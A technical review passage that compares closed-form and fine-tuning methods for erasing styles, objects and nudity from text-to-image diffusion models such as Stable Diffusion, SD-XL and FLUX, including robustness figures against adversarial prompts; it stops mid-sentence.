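Closed-form edits failed in DeepFloyd IF. When Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit in 2024 to the layers where a prompt swap had worked, the model produced meaningless images. They report the same failure for styles, objects and facts, although their published examples all use Van Gogh prompts.

### The T5 explanation

Basu and colleagues suspect that the text encoder limits LocoEdit. The method redirects only the last token of the subject, but T5's two-way attention can also put information about Van Gogh in the tokens for "house" or "style", which the edit doesn't change. Redirecting every token might remove that information, but they expected this to destroy too much of the information in the prompt.

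The hypothesis doesn't quite explain why the images were meaningless. If the edit had only missed part of the style, the model should still have drawn a house, with some of Van Gogh's brushwork left. Meaningless images suggest that the edit also greatly changed the keys and values of other tokens. This can happen when the embeddings in $X$ are nearly alike but have different targets, and the $\lambda$ of 0.01 that Basu and colleagues used for every model may have been too small to prevent it with T5.

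*Follow the Flow* shows more precisely where T5 puts a concept. The study ran a prompt through the encoder, kept the vector of a single token, replaced all the others with padding, and generated an image from the result. It then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared. In FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX that uses T5 as its main encoder, 89% of concepts had at least one token that was enough to produce them. Usually only one or two tokens were each enough on their own. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge" it was "Gate", and for "pelican" it was the fragment "lic". When the study removed the other tokens of each concept, about 98% of the images that had matched their prompts still did.

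T5 usually concentrates a concept in a few tokens, but the last token isn't always among them, and the study found no simple rule that predicts the position. Information also passed between different concepts in 11% of pairs, about as often backwards as forwards. LocoEdit may therefore struggle with T5 because it redirects the wrong token, which would be easier to fix than a style spread over the whole prompt. An editing method could run the study's masking test first and redirect only the tokens that carry the concept. However, the study mainly tested concrete nouns and adjectives, and a painter's style may behave differently.

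### When the text changes at every layer

SD3.5 and FLUX also use T5, together with CLIP. Unlike DeepFloyd, they put text tokens and image tokens through the same attention operation, as *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) describes for models of this kind. Image tokens take in information from the text, and text tokens take in information from the image, so each transformer block passes updated text vectors to the next.

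In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer computes its keys from the same table $c$. In SD3.5 and FLUX, block $\ell$ has its own table:

$$K_\ell=c_\ell W_\ell,\qquad c_{\ell+1}=F_\ell(c_\ell,z_\ell,t).$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the image features, $t$ is the denoising step, and $F_\ell$ is everything the block does to the text. After the first block, $c_\ell$ depends on an image that doesn't exist yet, so the prompt no longer determines a fixed $X$ for the formula. An editor could use text vectors recorded during sample runs, but the solution would fit only the recorded images and steps. An edit in one block also changes the vectors that reach every later block, which makes any edits already computed for those blocks slightly wrong.

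Both models also use a pooled text vector, as SD-XL and DeepFloyd do. A small network combines it with information about the noise level and uses the result to adjust the whole transformer. When Kumar and colleagues developed their own removal method, they found they had to change this route as well as the main one.

The text is still fixed before it enters the transformer, so in their work on double projections, Zhang and colleagues edit the embedding layers of FLUX's text encoders instead of its attention blocks. Their method first replaces the target concept with its projection onto a set of safe concepts. It then allows only weight changes orthogonal to the protected embeddings, much as SPEED does.

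UCE and double projections were each used to remove ten objects from FLUX, one at a time. A classifier recognised the target object in 90.6% of the unedited model's images, compared with 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after double projections. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by only 2.2 points with UCE and 0.6 points with double projections. UCE removed five objects completely, including cassette players and parachutes, but the classifier still recognised 63% of churches, 73% of gas pumps and 76% of golf balls.

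Closed-form edits can therefore work on FLUX if they act early enough. But anyone with the model's files can undo an edit to a text encoder by loading the original encoder instead.

Editing only one of the encoders is less effective. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports replacing FLUX's CLIP encoder with an edited one. This cut the number of images with nudity by nearly half and left the CLIP-Score on everyday captions unchanged. The unedited T5 encoder could still supply the concept, which probably explains much of the remaining nudity. DiffQuickFix, which also edits CLIP, had only a limited effect on FLUX.

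### Which blocks control a concept in a transformer?

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that matter for a concept in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. Several of them had also worked on LocoGen. Instead of trying every window of layers, they measured how much the concept's tokens add to the image in each block. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

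$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\|\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,v^h_j\,W^h_O\right\|,$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. Attention weights alone could mislead, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still add very little if its value vector is short.

Zarei and colleagues averaged these contributions over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks by the average. They then checked the highest-ranked blocks by giving them a different prompt from the rest of the model. For example, those blocks received "a character walking through a desert" while the rest of the model received "the Batman walking through a desert".

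FLUX's text vectors change from block to block, so the test had to run the model with both prompts and copy the text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the other run. LocoGen's basic test can therefore work without fixed text embeddings, but LocoEdit's formula can't use the result directly.

| Model | Blocks | Text encoder | Where the concepts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 28 | T5 | Spread out, with some blocks important for many concepts |
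| FLUX | 57 | T5 and CLIP | A few blocks for characters, celebrities and places, more for animals |
| SANA | 10 | Gemma, a language model | Mostly a narrow group of blocks |

In FLUX, swapping the prompt in only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP-Score for copyrighted characters. Concentration also varied within a category. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to suppress about 80% of artists' styles, but Picasso typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh about twelve. Twelve blocks are more than 40% of the model, so an edit confined to them would hardly be local. Van Gogh is the usual test case for style removal, but his style is unusually spread out, at least in PixArt-α.

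Abstract, simple styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones, but the evidence is thin. Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for a pattern in lists of artists, then checked the pattern against example pictures.

They also compared their ranking with a search like LocoGen's, which tested every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking was about 28 times faster but chose slightly worse blocks, so a block can add a lot to the image without being the best place to intervene.

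Zarei and colleagues removed concepts by fine-tuning the chosen blocks, five of 28 in PixArt-α, instead of using a closed-form edit. A closed-form edit should be possible in PixArt-α because the model receives T5 embeddings through ordinary cross-attention. Running LocoEdit on it would be a good test of the T5 explanation without DeepFloyd's other peculiarities.

### LocoEdit and UCE on four newer models

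Kumar and colleagues ran the widest test of closed-form edits outside U-Nets, on SD3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. They edited these models to remove styles and objects taken from the *UnlearnCanvas* test bed. The test bed's own style classifier recognised only 2% to 6% of the styles in images from these models, so they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, as the classifier. When two people checked 100 images, they agreed that 89 showed the intended style, and LLaVA classified 84 of those correctly.

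Their unlearning accuracy is hard to interpret without the results for the unedited models. Unedited FLUX produced a recognisable version of the requested style in only 31.8% of images, so it would get an unlearning accuracy of 68.2% with no edit.

| Share of images in which LLaVA did not recognise the requested style | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
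| FLUX | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% | 81.3% | 68.6% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% |

On FLUX, neither LocoEdit nor UCE measurably removed styles. On SD3.5, LocoEdit gained less than four points over the unedited model, while UCE gained 24. LocoEdit clearly worked on Infinity, gaining 20 points on the smaller model and 43 on the larger one.

The results for objects need little correction, since all four unedited models drew the right object about 95% of the time. LocoEdit's 36% unlearning accuracy for objects on FLUX is therefore a real, though weak, effect. LocoEdit also lowered the number of FLUX images with nudity from 605 to 335, and UCE lowered it to 173. FLUX may be a poor model for testing style removal, because it draws so few recognisable styles even before editing.

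LocoEdit also protected against adversarial prompts more effectively on Infinity-8B than on SD3.5. An attack called Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts that bring back a removed concept, succeeded 58% of the time on unedited SD3.5 and 57% after LocoEdit. On Infinity-8B, LocoEdit reduced the success rate from 56% to 23%.

These gains on Infinity came with a large drop in object accuracy, which fell by about 33 points in both models when LocoEdit removed a style. Accuracy on the other styles fell by less than four points. The edits seem to have damaged objects more than other styles, which is odd for a style edit. On FLUX, object accuracy fell by 12 points after LocoEdit and by 19 after UCE, even though the styles were no less recognisable than before.

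LocoEdit's weakness on SD3.5 and FLUX may come partly from the use of a generic ablation test instead of LocoGen's search. The test selected layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX, and Kumar and colleagues edited those same three layers in each model for every concept. The results of Zarei and colleagues suggest that using the same layers for every concept is a poor choice, because different concepts depend on different blocks and some depend on many.

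UCE, which edits every layer, removed most objects from both models, so changes in the text vectors don't rule out a useful closed-form edit. The vectors in later blocks may still be similar enough to the original ones for the edit to work there too.

The comparison also calls for caution because Kumar and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for LocoEdit and UCE than for their own. They describe the LocoEdit set-up without giving a value for $\lambda$ or explaining which text vectors they used to compute edits for the later blocks of SD3.5 and FLUX. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, were promoting another method but reached a similar conclusion about older removal techniques adapted to these models. They found that these either failed to remove harmful content reliably or removed too much.

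### Does T5 prevent closed-form edits?

Infinity keeps its text embeddings fixed, but they come from Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. LocoEdit still removed most objects from this model, so a T5-type encoder alone isn't enough to make LocoEdit fail.

The T5 explanation could still be partly right. In 2024, Basu and colleagues redirected only the last subject token. Kumar and colleagues describe redirecting a concept's embeddings but don't say that they used only the last token. If they redirected all of the concept's tokens, their edit would have avoided the problem Basu and colleagues describe. The large losses to other objects would also fit the earlier warning that redirecting many tokens destroys too much information.

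The FLUX results from Zhang and colleagues fit either view. The team removed objects from a model that relies on T5, but did so by editing the embedding layers, which come before the encoder's attention moves information between tokens.

Changes in the text vectors can't explain the failure in DeepFloyd either, since its text embeddings are fixed. Its hybrid attention layers are another possible cause. Text and image positions share one softmax in these layers, so a text key that becomes abnormally large could draw attention away from the image positions, which might produce meaningless pictures. Repeating the DeepFloyd edit with a larger $\lambda$, and then with different tokens, would help separate these explanations.

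Model size may also affect how well these edits work, as Novello and Tonello argue for SD-XL, but a larger model isn't always harder to edit. In Infinity, LocoEdit removed styles better from the eight-billion-parameter model than from the two-billion-parameter one.

### Ten removals in a row

Owners of a public model may receive removal requests one at a time. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten concepts in succession and compared this with removing them all in a single edit. Each successive edit started from the weights left by the previous one.

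The formula shows why the order of work matters. LocoEdit turns $\hat W$ into $M_1\hat W$, where $M_1$ depends on the first removed concept. A second edit multiplies the result by another matrix and gives $M_2M_1\hat W$. Suppose each edit uses one prompt, with old embeddings $x_1$ and $x_2$ and replacements $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. With a small $\lambda$, the two edits together treat the first concept as if its embedding were

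$$x_1M_2M_1\approx x_1'+\frac{x_1\cdot x_2}{\|x_2\|^2+\lambda}\,(x_2'-x_2)M_1.$$

After the first edit alone, the first concept's embedding is close to $x_1'$. The second edit shifts it, and the shift grows with the overlap between the two removed concepts. If $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0.8,0.6)$ and the replacement for both is $(0,1)$, the first concept ends at about $(0,0.68)$ instead of $(0,1)$. Each further edit shifts it again, along with concepts that nobody asked to remove. A joint edit takes all the targets into account at once, so no later edit disturbs an earlier one.

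Kumar and colleagues score each method by averaging the two kinds of retain accuracy, then averaging that figure with unlearning accuracy. When objects were removed one after another, LocoEdit's score fell by more than 30 points on SD3.5 and Infinity-8B by the tenth removal, and UCE's declined steadily. On FLUX, both methods lost about 15 to 20 points. Removing styles one after another also lowered both methods' scores sharply. Scores for joint edits started higher and declined more slowly as the number of concepts grew.

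This score also needs a comparison with the unedited model. For styles, unedited FLUX would score about 66 and a single LocoEdit edit scores 62, so by this measure the edit is worse than no edit. For objects on SD3.5, the unedited model would score about 42 and a single LocoEdit edit scores 55. A 30-point fall from 55 would leave the model at 25, about 17 points below the unedited model.

An owner can avoid the errors specific to successive edits by keeping a copy of the original weights. When a new request arrives, the owner can add the concept to the full list and compute one joint edit from that copy. The model will still lose some quality as the list grows.

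## What is gained and lost against fine-tuning?

Closed-form editing requires no image generation, while fine-tuning needs partly denoised images at every step. But fine-tuning measures error in the model's prediction, which is much closer to the final image than the keys and values used in closed-form editing. The fine-tuning methods usually used for comparison are ESD and Concept Ablation, both from 2023.

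### ESD: training away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the name of the concept and no training images. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model in training partly denoises a random image for the prompt, such as "Van Gogh".
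2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference shows which way the prompt pushes the image.
3. A gradient step moves the trained model's prediction in the opposite direction.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss as the average, over images and denoising steps, of

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)]\big)\right\|^2,$$

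where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $\theta^*$ for the frozen weights, $x_t$ for the noisy image, $c$ for the prompt and $\eta$ for the strength of the removal.

Let $d$ be the difference in square brackets. For the prompt, the original model predicts $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)+d$, and the training target is $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta d$. Guidance with weight $w$ multiplies these offsets by $w$, so the sampler follows $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)+wd$ before training and $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-w\eta d$ after perfect training, provided the prediction without a prompt stays the same. A Van Gogh prompt then steers the image away from Van Gogh, but the loss doesn't specify what the image should show instead.

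ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net, including self-attention. Self-attention contributes to a car in the picture whether or not the prompt contains the word "car", so ESD-u can weaken a concept that the prompt doesn't name. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity. They recommend ESD-x for artists, because ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from pictures in other artists' styles. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly compares against ESD-x for the same reason.

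### Concept Ablation: training toward a broader concept

Concept Ablation, introduced in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), steers the model from the concept being removed toward a broader "anchor" concept chosen by the user, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the model generates 1,000 images from them. A second version of each prompt replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat".

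Training adds noise to one of the cat images and compares the model's predictions for the two prompts. Apart from a weight that depends on the denoising step, the loss is

$$\left\|\Phi(x_t,c)-\Phi(x_t,c^*)\right\|,$$

where $\Phi$ is the model, $c$ the prompt about a cat and $c^*$ the prompt about Grumpy Cat. The gradient passes only through the second prediction, so Grumpy Cat moves toward ordinary cats and not the other way round. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", a second term keeps training the model on ordinary cat images with ordinary cat prompts.

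Kumari and colleagues also tried training the model to predict badly for the unwanted concept, but this damaged similar concepts. Pairing Grumpy Cat prompts with random cat pictures worked better, but it took longer than matching the model's predictions for "Grumpy Cat" and "cat", and it preserved similar concepts less well.

Concept Ablation and LocoEdit have nearly the same goal. LocoEdit matches the keys and values of "Van Gogh" to those of "painting", while Concept Ablation matches the model's predictions for them. One version of Concept Ablation trains only the key and value matrices, the same weights that TIME and UCE edit, so it differs from those methods in how it chooses the new weights.

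### What can training do that a formula can't?

The prediction depends on everything between the keys and the image, including the softmax and the later layers. LocoEdit's formula weights errors in every coordinate of a key equally, whereas fine-tuning can correct the errors that affect the prediction and leave the rest. Fine-tuning also uses the whole prompt, so it can adjust the keys and values of "style" and the end marker as well as those of "gogh". It can spread the change across layers that are trained together, while the formula solves for each matrix separately.

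Training can also change weights that a formula based on the prompt can't, such as those in self-attention and feed-forward layers. These layers have image-dependent inputs and nonlinear functions around them, but gradient steps can still update their weights, which is why ESD-u is possible.

The editor is also free to choose an objective that has no closed-form solution. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, train only the key and value matrices, and most of their loss measures keys and values rather than predictions. But they compare directions instead of squared distances. If $p$ is the embedding of the unwanted concept, written as a column, and $W_0$ and $W$ are the old and new matrices, one term is

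$$\max\big(\cos(Wp,\,W_0p)-m,\;0\big).$$

This term pushes the new output away from the old one until their cosine falls to $m$, and then stops. Another term keeps the output close enough to that of a broader concept. When Chatthee and colleagues replaced the cosines with squared distances, the method preserved other concepts much less well for the same amount of removal. This fits with what Sun and colleagues found earlier, that rotating a layer's outputs changed a picture of a cat more than halving them did.

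The model's noise prediction at one step is only a proxy for the finished picture. Chatthee and colleagues argue that errors in this prediction mostly reflect low-level visual structure. A method can therefore spoil the image but leave the subject recognizable.

Training doesn't avoid spillover between related concepts either. For a key matrix, $K=cW$, so the gradient of a loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=c^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial K}.$$

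A plain gradient step of size $s$ changes the key of another embedding $u$ by

$$-s\,(u\,c^\top)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial K}.$$

The row $u\,c^\top$ contains the overlaps between $u$ and the tokens of the training prompt. As with a closed-form edit, embeddings that overlap more with the target tend to move more. This relation is looser in practice because ESD and many other methods use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight.

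Using the whole prompt also has a drawback, because the prompt includes the start marker. Unless the training keeps that marker's key and value fixed, as SPEED does, it can change every image the model makes.

### How much faster is a closed-form edit?

The thousandfold speed-up that Basu and colleagues report for DiffQuickFix is plausible, since Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept, which is 1,000 times 0.3 seconds. The exact ratio depends on the training schedule. The ESD paper uses 1,000 gradient steps, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 for ESD, 100 for Concept Ablation and a single update for UCE. It also tests an add-on to Concept Ablation that limits damage to other concepts and needs 2,000 steps per request, or 1,000 for a style.

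LocoEdit has an extra cost because it must first find the layers. Kumar and colleagues measured this on two large models.

| | One-time preparation | Each concept | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoEdit on SD3.5 | 300 s | 0.5 s | 3 GB |
| LocoEdit on FLUX | 400 s | 0.5 s | 4 GB |
| UCE on SD3.5 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 8 GB |
| UCE on FLUX | 5 s | 0.5 s | 10 GB |

For a single concept on FLUX, LocoEdit takes nearly seven minutes, longer than the five minutes Concept Ablation takes on the much smaller Stable Diffusion. The search for which layers to edit is worthwhile when many requests can reuse its result. Removing 100 concepts one at a time would take 450 seconds if they all used the same layers, but about 11 hours if each needed its own search. Running Concept Ablation 100 times on Stable Diffusion would take a little over eight hours.

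Neither LocoEdit nor fine-tuning adds time per image. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) timed SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of SD-XL, after edits with ESD and UCE. Both edited models took within 0.3% of the original model's 0.68 seconds per image.

Both approaches also take far less compute than retraining. According to the ESD paper, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on images filtered to remove explicit content took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, v2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for v1.4.

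### LocoEdit's own comparison

Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with other methods, including ESD and Concept Ablation, on Stable Diffusion v1.5. LocoEdit was about as good as the others for styles and slightly weaker for objects. It did better on facts, but only against DiffQuickFix, because the trained methods do not edit facts. DiffQuickFix also failed on some facts in v2.1 that LocoEdit updated correctly.

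Of the two trained methods, Concept Ablation would be easier to extend to facts. It could in principle use "Joe Biden" as the anchor for "president of the United States". ESD's loss doesn't include a replacement concept, so it can only push the model away from the previous president.

The comparison provides little evidence about collateral change, because the test on 320 everyday prompts included DiffQuickFix but neither trained method. In *UnlearnCanvas*, ESD preserved other styles and objects much better than UCE did, but that advantage doesn't hold in every test.

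### The same four concepts in SD-XL

On SD-XL, Xiahou and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune, which switches off selected neurons. Each cell below gives unlearning accuracy first, then the FID between the edited and original models' images for prompts without the removed concept. A higher FID means more collateral change.

| SD-XL | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
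| ESD, trained | 61.6% / 63 | 92.8% / 164 | 2% / 47 | 10% / 50 |
| UCE, closed-form | 51.6% / 139 | 92.4% / 63 | 2% / 90 | 34% / 95 |
| ConceptPrune, pruning | 100% / 259 | 93.6% / 183 | 42% / 225 | 76% / 122 |

On average, ESD and UCE removed similar amounts (41.6% and 45.0%), and both failed almost completely on churches. ConceptPrune removed much more (77.9%) but had the highest FID for every concept.

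Van Gogh is the fairest concept for comparing collateral change here, because all three methods had nearly equal unlearning accuracy on it. UCE changed other images far less than ESD did, the reverse of the *UnlearnCanvas* result. For nudity, ESD did better on both measures. The choice of weights may matter, since Xiahou and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers for Van Gogh and the other layers for the remaining three concepts.

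The Van Gogh percentages are doubtful. Xiahou and colleagues give no figures for unedited SD-XL, and their classifier missed the style in 58% of the images that unedited SDXL-Turbo made in one step, compared with 8% of those it made in four. Novello and Tonello, using CLIP, still recognized Van Gogh in 86% of SD-XL images after a UCE edit, so the 92.4% figure may partly reflect the classifier or the prompts. The church and parachute figures move in steps of two points, which suggests that each was measured on only about 50 images.

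On Stable Diffusion v1.4, all three methods removed about the same share of churches as of parachutes:

| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 77.2% | 98.0% | 60% | 58% | 87 |
| UCE | 80.8% | 60.0% | 62% | 62% | 65 |
| ConceptPrune | 69.6% | 81.6% | 28% | 26% | 81 |

Unlearning accuracy for churches fell from about 60% on v1.4 to 2% on SD-XL for both ESD and UCE. SD-XL is therefore difficult for fine-tuning (ESD) as well as closed-form editing (UCE). Both methods used settings from their official code, so better tuning for SD-XL might recover some of the loss.

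Training can also depend on how many steps the sampler takes. On SDXL-Turbo with one step, ESD's average unlearning accuracy was 17.2%, slightly below the unedited model's 17.8%, while UCE reached 41.5%. With four steps, the figures were 28.2% for ESD, 31.7% for UCE and 5.5% for the unedited model. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that ESD needs many denoising steps to work on. ESD's one high score, 82.8% for parachutes with four steps, came from dense, abstract, cartoonish pictures. A closed-form edit has an advantage here because its keys and values don't depend on the number of steps.

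### Trained methods on FLUX

Results on FLUX vary even more between trained methods. In Kumar and colleagues' test of nudity removal, the trained method EraseAnything removed nearly as much as UCE and affected image quality much less. It left 199 inappropriate images, compared with 173 for UCE and 335 for LocoEdit. Its FID was 21.8, almost the same as the unedited model's 21.3, while UCE raised FID to 30.7 and LocoEdit to 26.7.

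ESD erased concepts more thoroughly than UCE in a small test by Chatthee and colleagues with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. A classifier recognized none of the removed concepts after ESD but still recognized 33% after UCE, whose failures included Mickey Mouse. However, ESD also visibly changed Donald Duck, and its CMMD, which like FID measures the difference between two sets of images, was 1,512, compared with 268 for UCE. The push–pull method left 1% recognizable with a CMMD of 240, so training can beat UCE on both measures if the objective limits how far a concept moves.

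### Resistance to reworded prompts

Kumari and colleagues found that whether a misspelled name can bring back a removed concept depends on which weights are trained. Training only the word embedding of "Grumpy Cat" preserved similar concepts slightly better, but small spelling mistakes easily brought the cat back. Training the key and value matrices held up well against such mistakes.

Deliberate attempts to recover a removed concept are harder to resist. Chatthee and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then ran two automated attacks, UnlearnDiff and CCE. The first column below gives the success rate before the UnlearnDiff attack, and the last column shows how much images for everyday captions changed.

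| | Before the attack | After UnlearnDiff | After CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41% | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| ESD | 26% | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 20% | 88% | – | – |
| Push–pull | 8% | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |
| DUO | 2% | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |

ESD and Concept Ablation removed more nudity than UCE under normal conditions, but UnlearnDiff recovered it from all three about nine times out of ten. DUO and STEREO, which Chatthee and colleagues describe as optimized for robustness, resisted the attack much better, but STEREO also made very large changes to ordinary images.

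The push–pull method edits the same matrices as UCE and did better in every column, which again suggests that UCE's objective is part of the problem. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because Chatthee and colleagues gave methods that need a list of concepts to protect only the broader anchor concept, which removes much of UCE's main safeguard.

On SDXL-Turbo, neither UCE nor ESD gave much protection against MMA, a set of adversarial prompts, though UCE was slightly more resistant. These prompts produced nudity 42.0% of the time in the unedited model, 38.2% after ESD and 36.7% after UCE.

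The text encoder may be a better place for robust training. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes AdvUn, a method based on ESD whose developers tried training different layers in the encoder and the U-Net of v1.4. Training the encoder gave the best resistance to adversarial prompts, though a user with the model's files can undo it as easily as a closed-form edit to the encoder.

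### Finding the layers first, then training them

An editor can also use localization to choose which parts of a model to train. Zarei and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks. Xiahou and colleagues narrowed training further, to a single cross-attention block, which in SD-XL contains several transformer layers with their self-attention and feed-forward parts.

They run a small set of prompts through the model once and record what enters the block. A sparse autoencoder supplies the outputs that the block should produce without the concept. Training then minimizes

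$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\|f(x)-y\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{|D_o|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_o}\|f(x)-y\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the block, $D_c$ holds the recorded inputs and corrected outputs for the unwanted concept, and $D_o$ holds the inputs and original outputs for other prompts. UCE's objective also has one term for removal and one for protection. The difference is that $f$ is nonlinear, so the solution takes many gradient steps.

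Because the rest of the U-Net doesn't have to run during training, 100 passes over the data took 670 seconds instead of 1,250. Lower-precision arithmetic cut each pass from 6.7 to 1.3 seconds, which brought the total to a little over two minutes. This is much slower than a closed-form edit but faster than Concept Ablation, which takes five minutes.

Training one block isn't necessarily a small change. The block makes up 13.6% of SDXL-Turbo's U-Net, slightly more than the 13.3% that UCE changes by editing every key and value matrix. ESD changes 21.3%.

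The blocks that Xiahou and colleagues selected in SD-XL agree well with LocoGen's results. They chose a downsampling block containing cross-attention layers 14 to 23 for churches and parachutes, and an upsampling block containing layers 44 to 53 for Van Gogh, counting layers from 0 in the order the image passes through them. LocoGen located objects at layer 15 and styles at layer 45. This agreement is encouraging because the two searches work differently, although Xiahou and colleagues had only four blocks to choose from.

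How well two removals combined also depended on which blocks held the concepts. Nudity and Van Gogh were in different blocks, so Xiahou and colleagues could train each block separately and put both into one model. Unlearning accuracy stayed at 98% for nudity and 93% for Van Gogh, though the FID for other prompts rose from 90 to 106 in the nudity test and from 77 to 86 in the Van Gogh test. Churches and parachutes shared a block, so the researchers had to train it on one removal after the other, and unlearning accuracy for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

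## Can a style be removed by switching off a few neurons?

LocoEdit recomputes every weight in the matrices it edits. In 2024, Basu and colleagues also tried a smaller intervention in Stable Diffusion v1.5, leaving the weights unchanged and setting some outputs of the key and value matrices to zero while the model generated an image. This made an artist's style fade, and they concluded that a few neurons can hold knowledge of a style.

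### How the experiment chose its neurons

In the layers that control style, each key or value matrix has 1,280 neurons. To find the ones that respond to Van Gogh, Basu and colleagues collected prompts with and without his name. They multiplied the embedding of each prompt's last subject token by the matrix, which gives one number per neuron for each prompt. This step needs only the text encoder and the matrix, not generated images.

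They then computed a z-score for each neuron. The paper doesn't print the formula, but the standard one for two groups is

$$z_j=\frac{\bar a_j-\bar b_j}{\sqrt{s_{a,j}^2/N_1+s_{b,j}^2/N_2}},$$

where $\bar a_j$ and $\bar b_j$ are neuron $j$'s average outputs with and without the name, $s_{a,j}^2$ and $s_{b,j}^2$ are the variances, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of prompts. The ranking uses the absolute value, so a neuron whose output drops when the name appears counts as much as one whose output rises.

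Basu and colleagues switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons (2.3%, 3.9% or 7.8%). They describe ranking the neurons of each matrix separately, so "100 neurons" may well mean 100 in every key and value matrix of the controlling layers. That would be 200 neurons if the style has one controlling layer and 400 if it has two.

The test covered Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí, Picasso and two contemporary artists, Jeremy Mann and Greg Rutkowski, with 8 to 11 prompts each. Each image was scored with CLIP against the text "style of [artist]", and the average score fell for the artists tested. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse. Basu and colleagues suggest that the same neurons also carry information about other visual attributes.

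### What the result leaves open

The smallest set had 30 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what a single neuron can do. It also tested only v1.5, not SD-XL.

The most important gap in the reported results is the lack of a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Switching off any 100 of the 1,280 neurons could damage the picture, and that alone would lower the CLIP-Score. A fair test would also switch off random sets of the same size and compare the loss of style at the same level of damage to images from everyday prompts. Basu and colleagues report no scores on everyday prompts for the neuron edit.

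The prompts used to choose the neurons also overlapped with those used to judge the result. For each artist, the neurons were chosen using all 57 test prompts with that artist's name inserted, including the artist's own 8 to 11. The overlap is less serious because the ranking doesn't use images or CLIP-Scores, but the test doesn't show how well the edit works with other wordings.

The 57 prompts also contain fewer than 57 independent examples. Ten begin with "In the style of" and the artist's name. Because CLIP's attention is causal, the last token of the name has the same embedding in all ten. Another two begin with the name itself, so they also share an embedding with each other. That leaves at most 47 different embeddings.

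The prompts without Van Gogh's name didn't name any other artist, so a neuron that responds to every painter can rank as high as one that responds only to Van Gogh. Adding prompts for Monet and Picasso to the comparison group would help separate the two, and would show whether removing Van Gogh's neurons harms the model's imitation of other painters.

Ranking neurons by z-score can also place a small, consistent change above a large, variable one. Suppose one neuron's average output rises from 0 to 0.1 when the name appears, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another's rises from 1 to 3, with a standard deviation of 2. With 57 prompts in each group, the first neuron gets a z-score of about 27 and the second only about 5, although the name changes the second neuron's output 20 times as much.

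Setting a neuron's output to zero can remove more than the style. If a neuron outputs 5 for "painting" and 6 for "gogh", only the difference of 1 distinguishes the two, but switching the neuron off removes all 6. Setting the output to 5 would remove only that difference.

### A column for every prompt

Switching off neuron $j$ amounts to zeroing column $j$ of the matrix, $w_j$. If $e_j$ is a row with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the output for any embedding $u$ changes by

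$$uW-u\hat W=-(u\cdot w_j)\,e_j.$$

For a closed-form edit that redirects $x$ to $x'$, the change is

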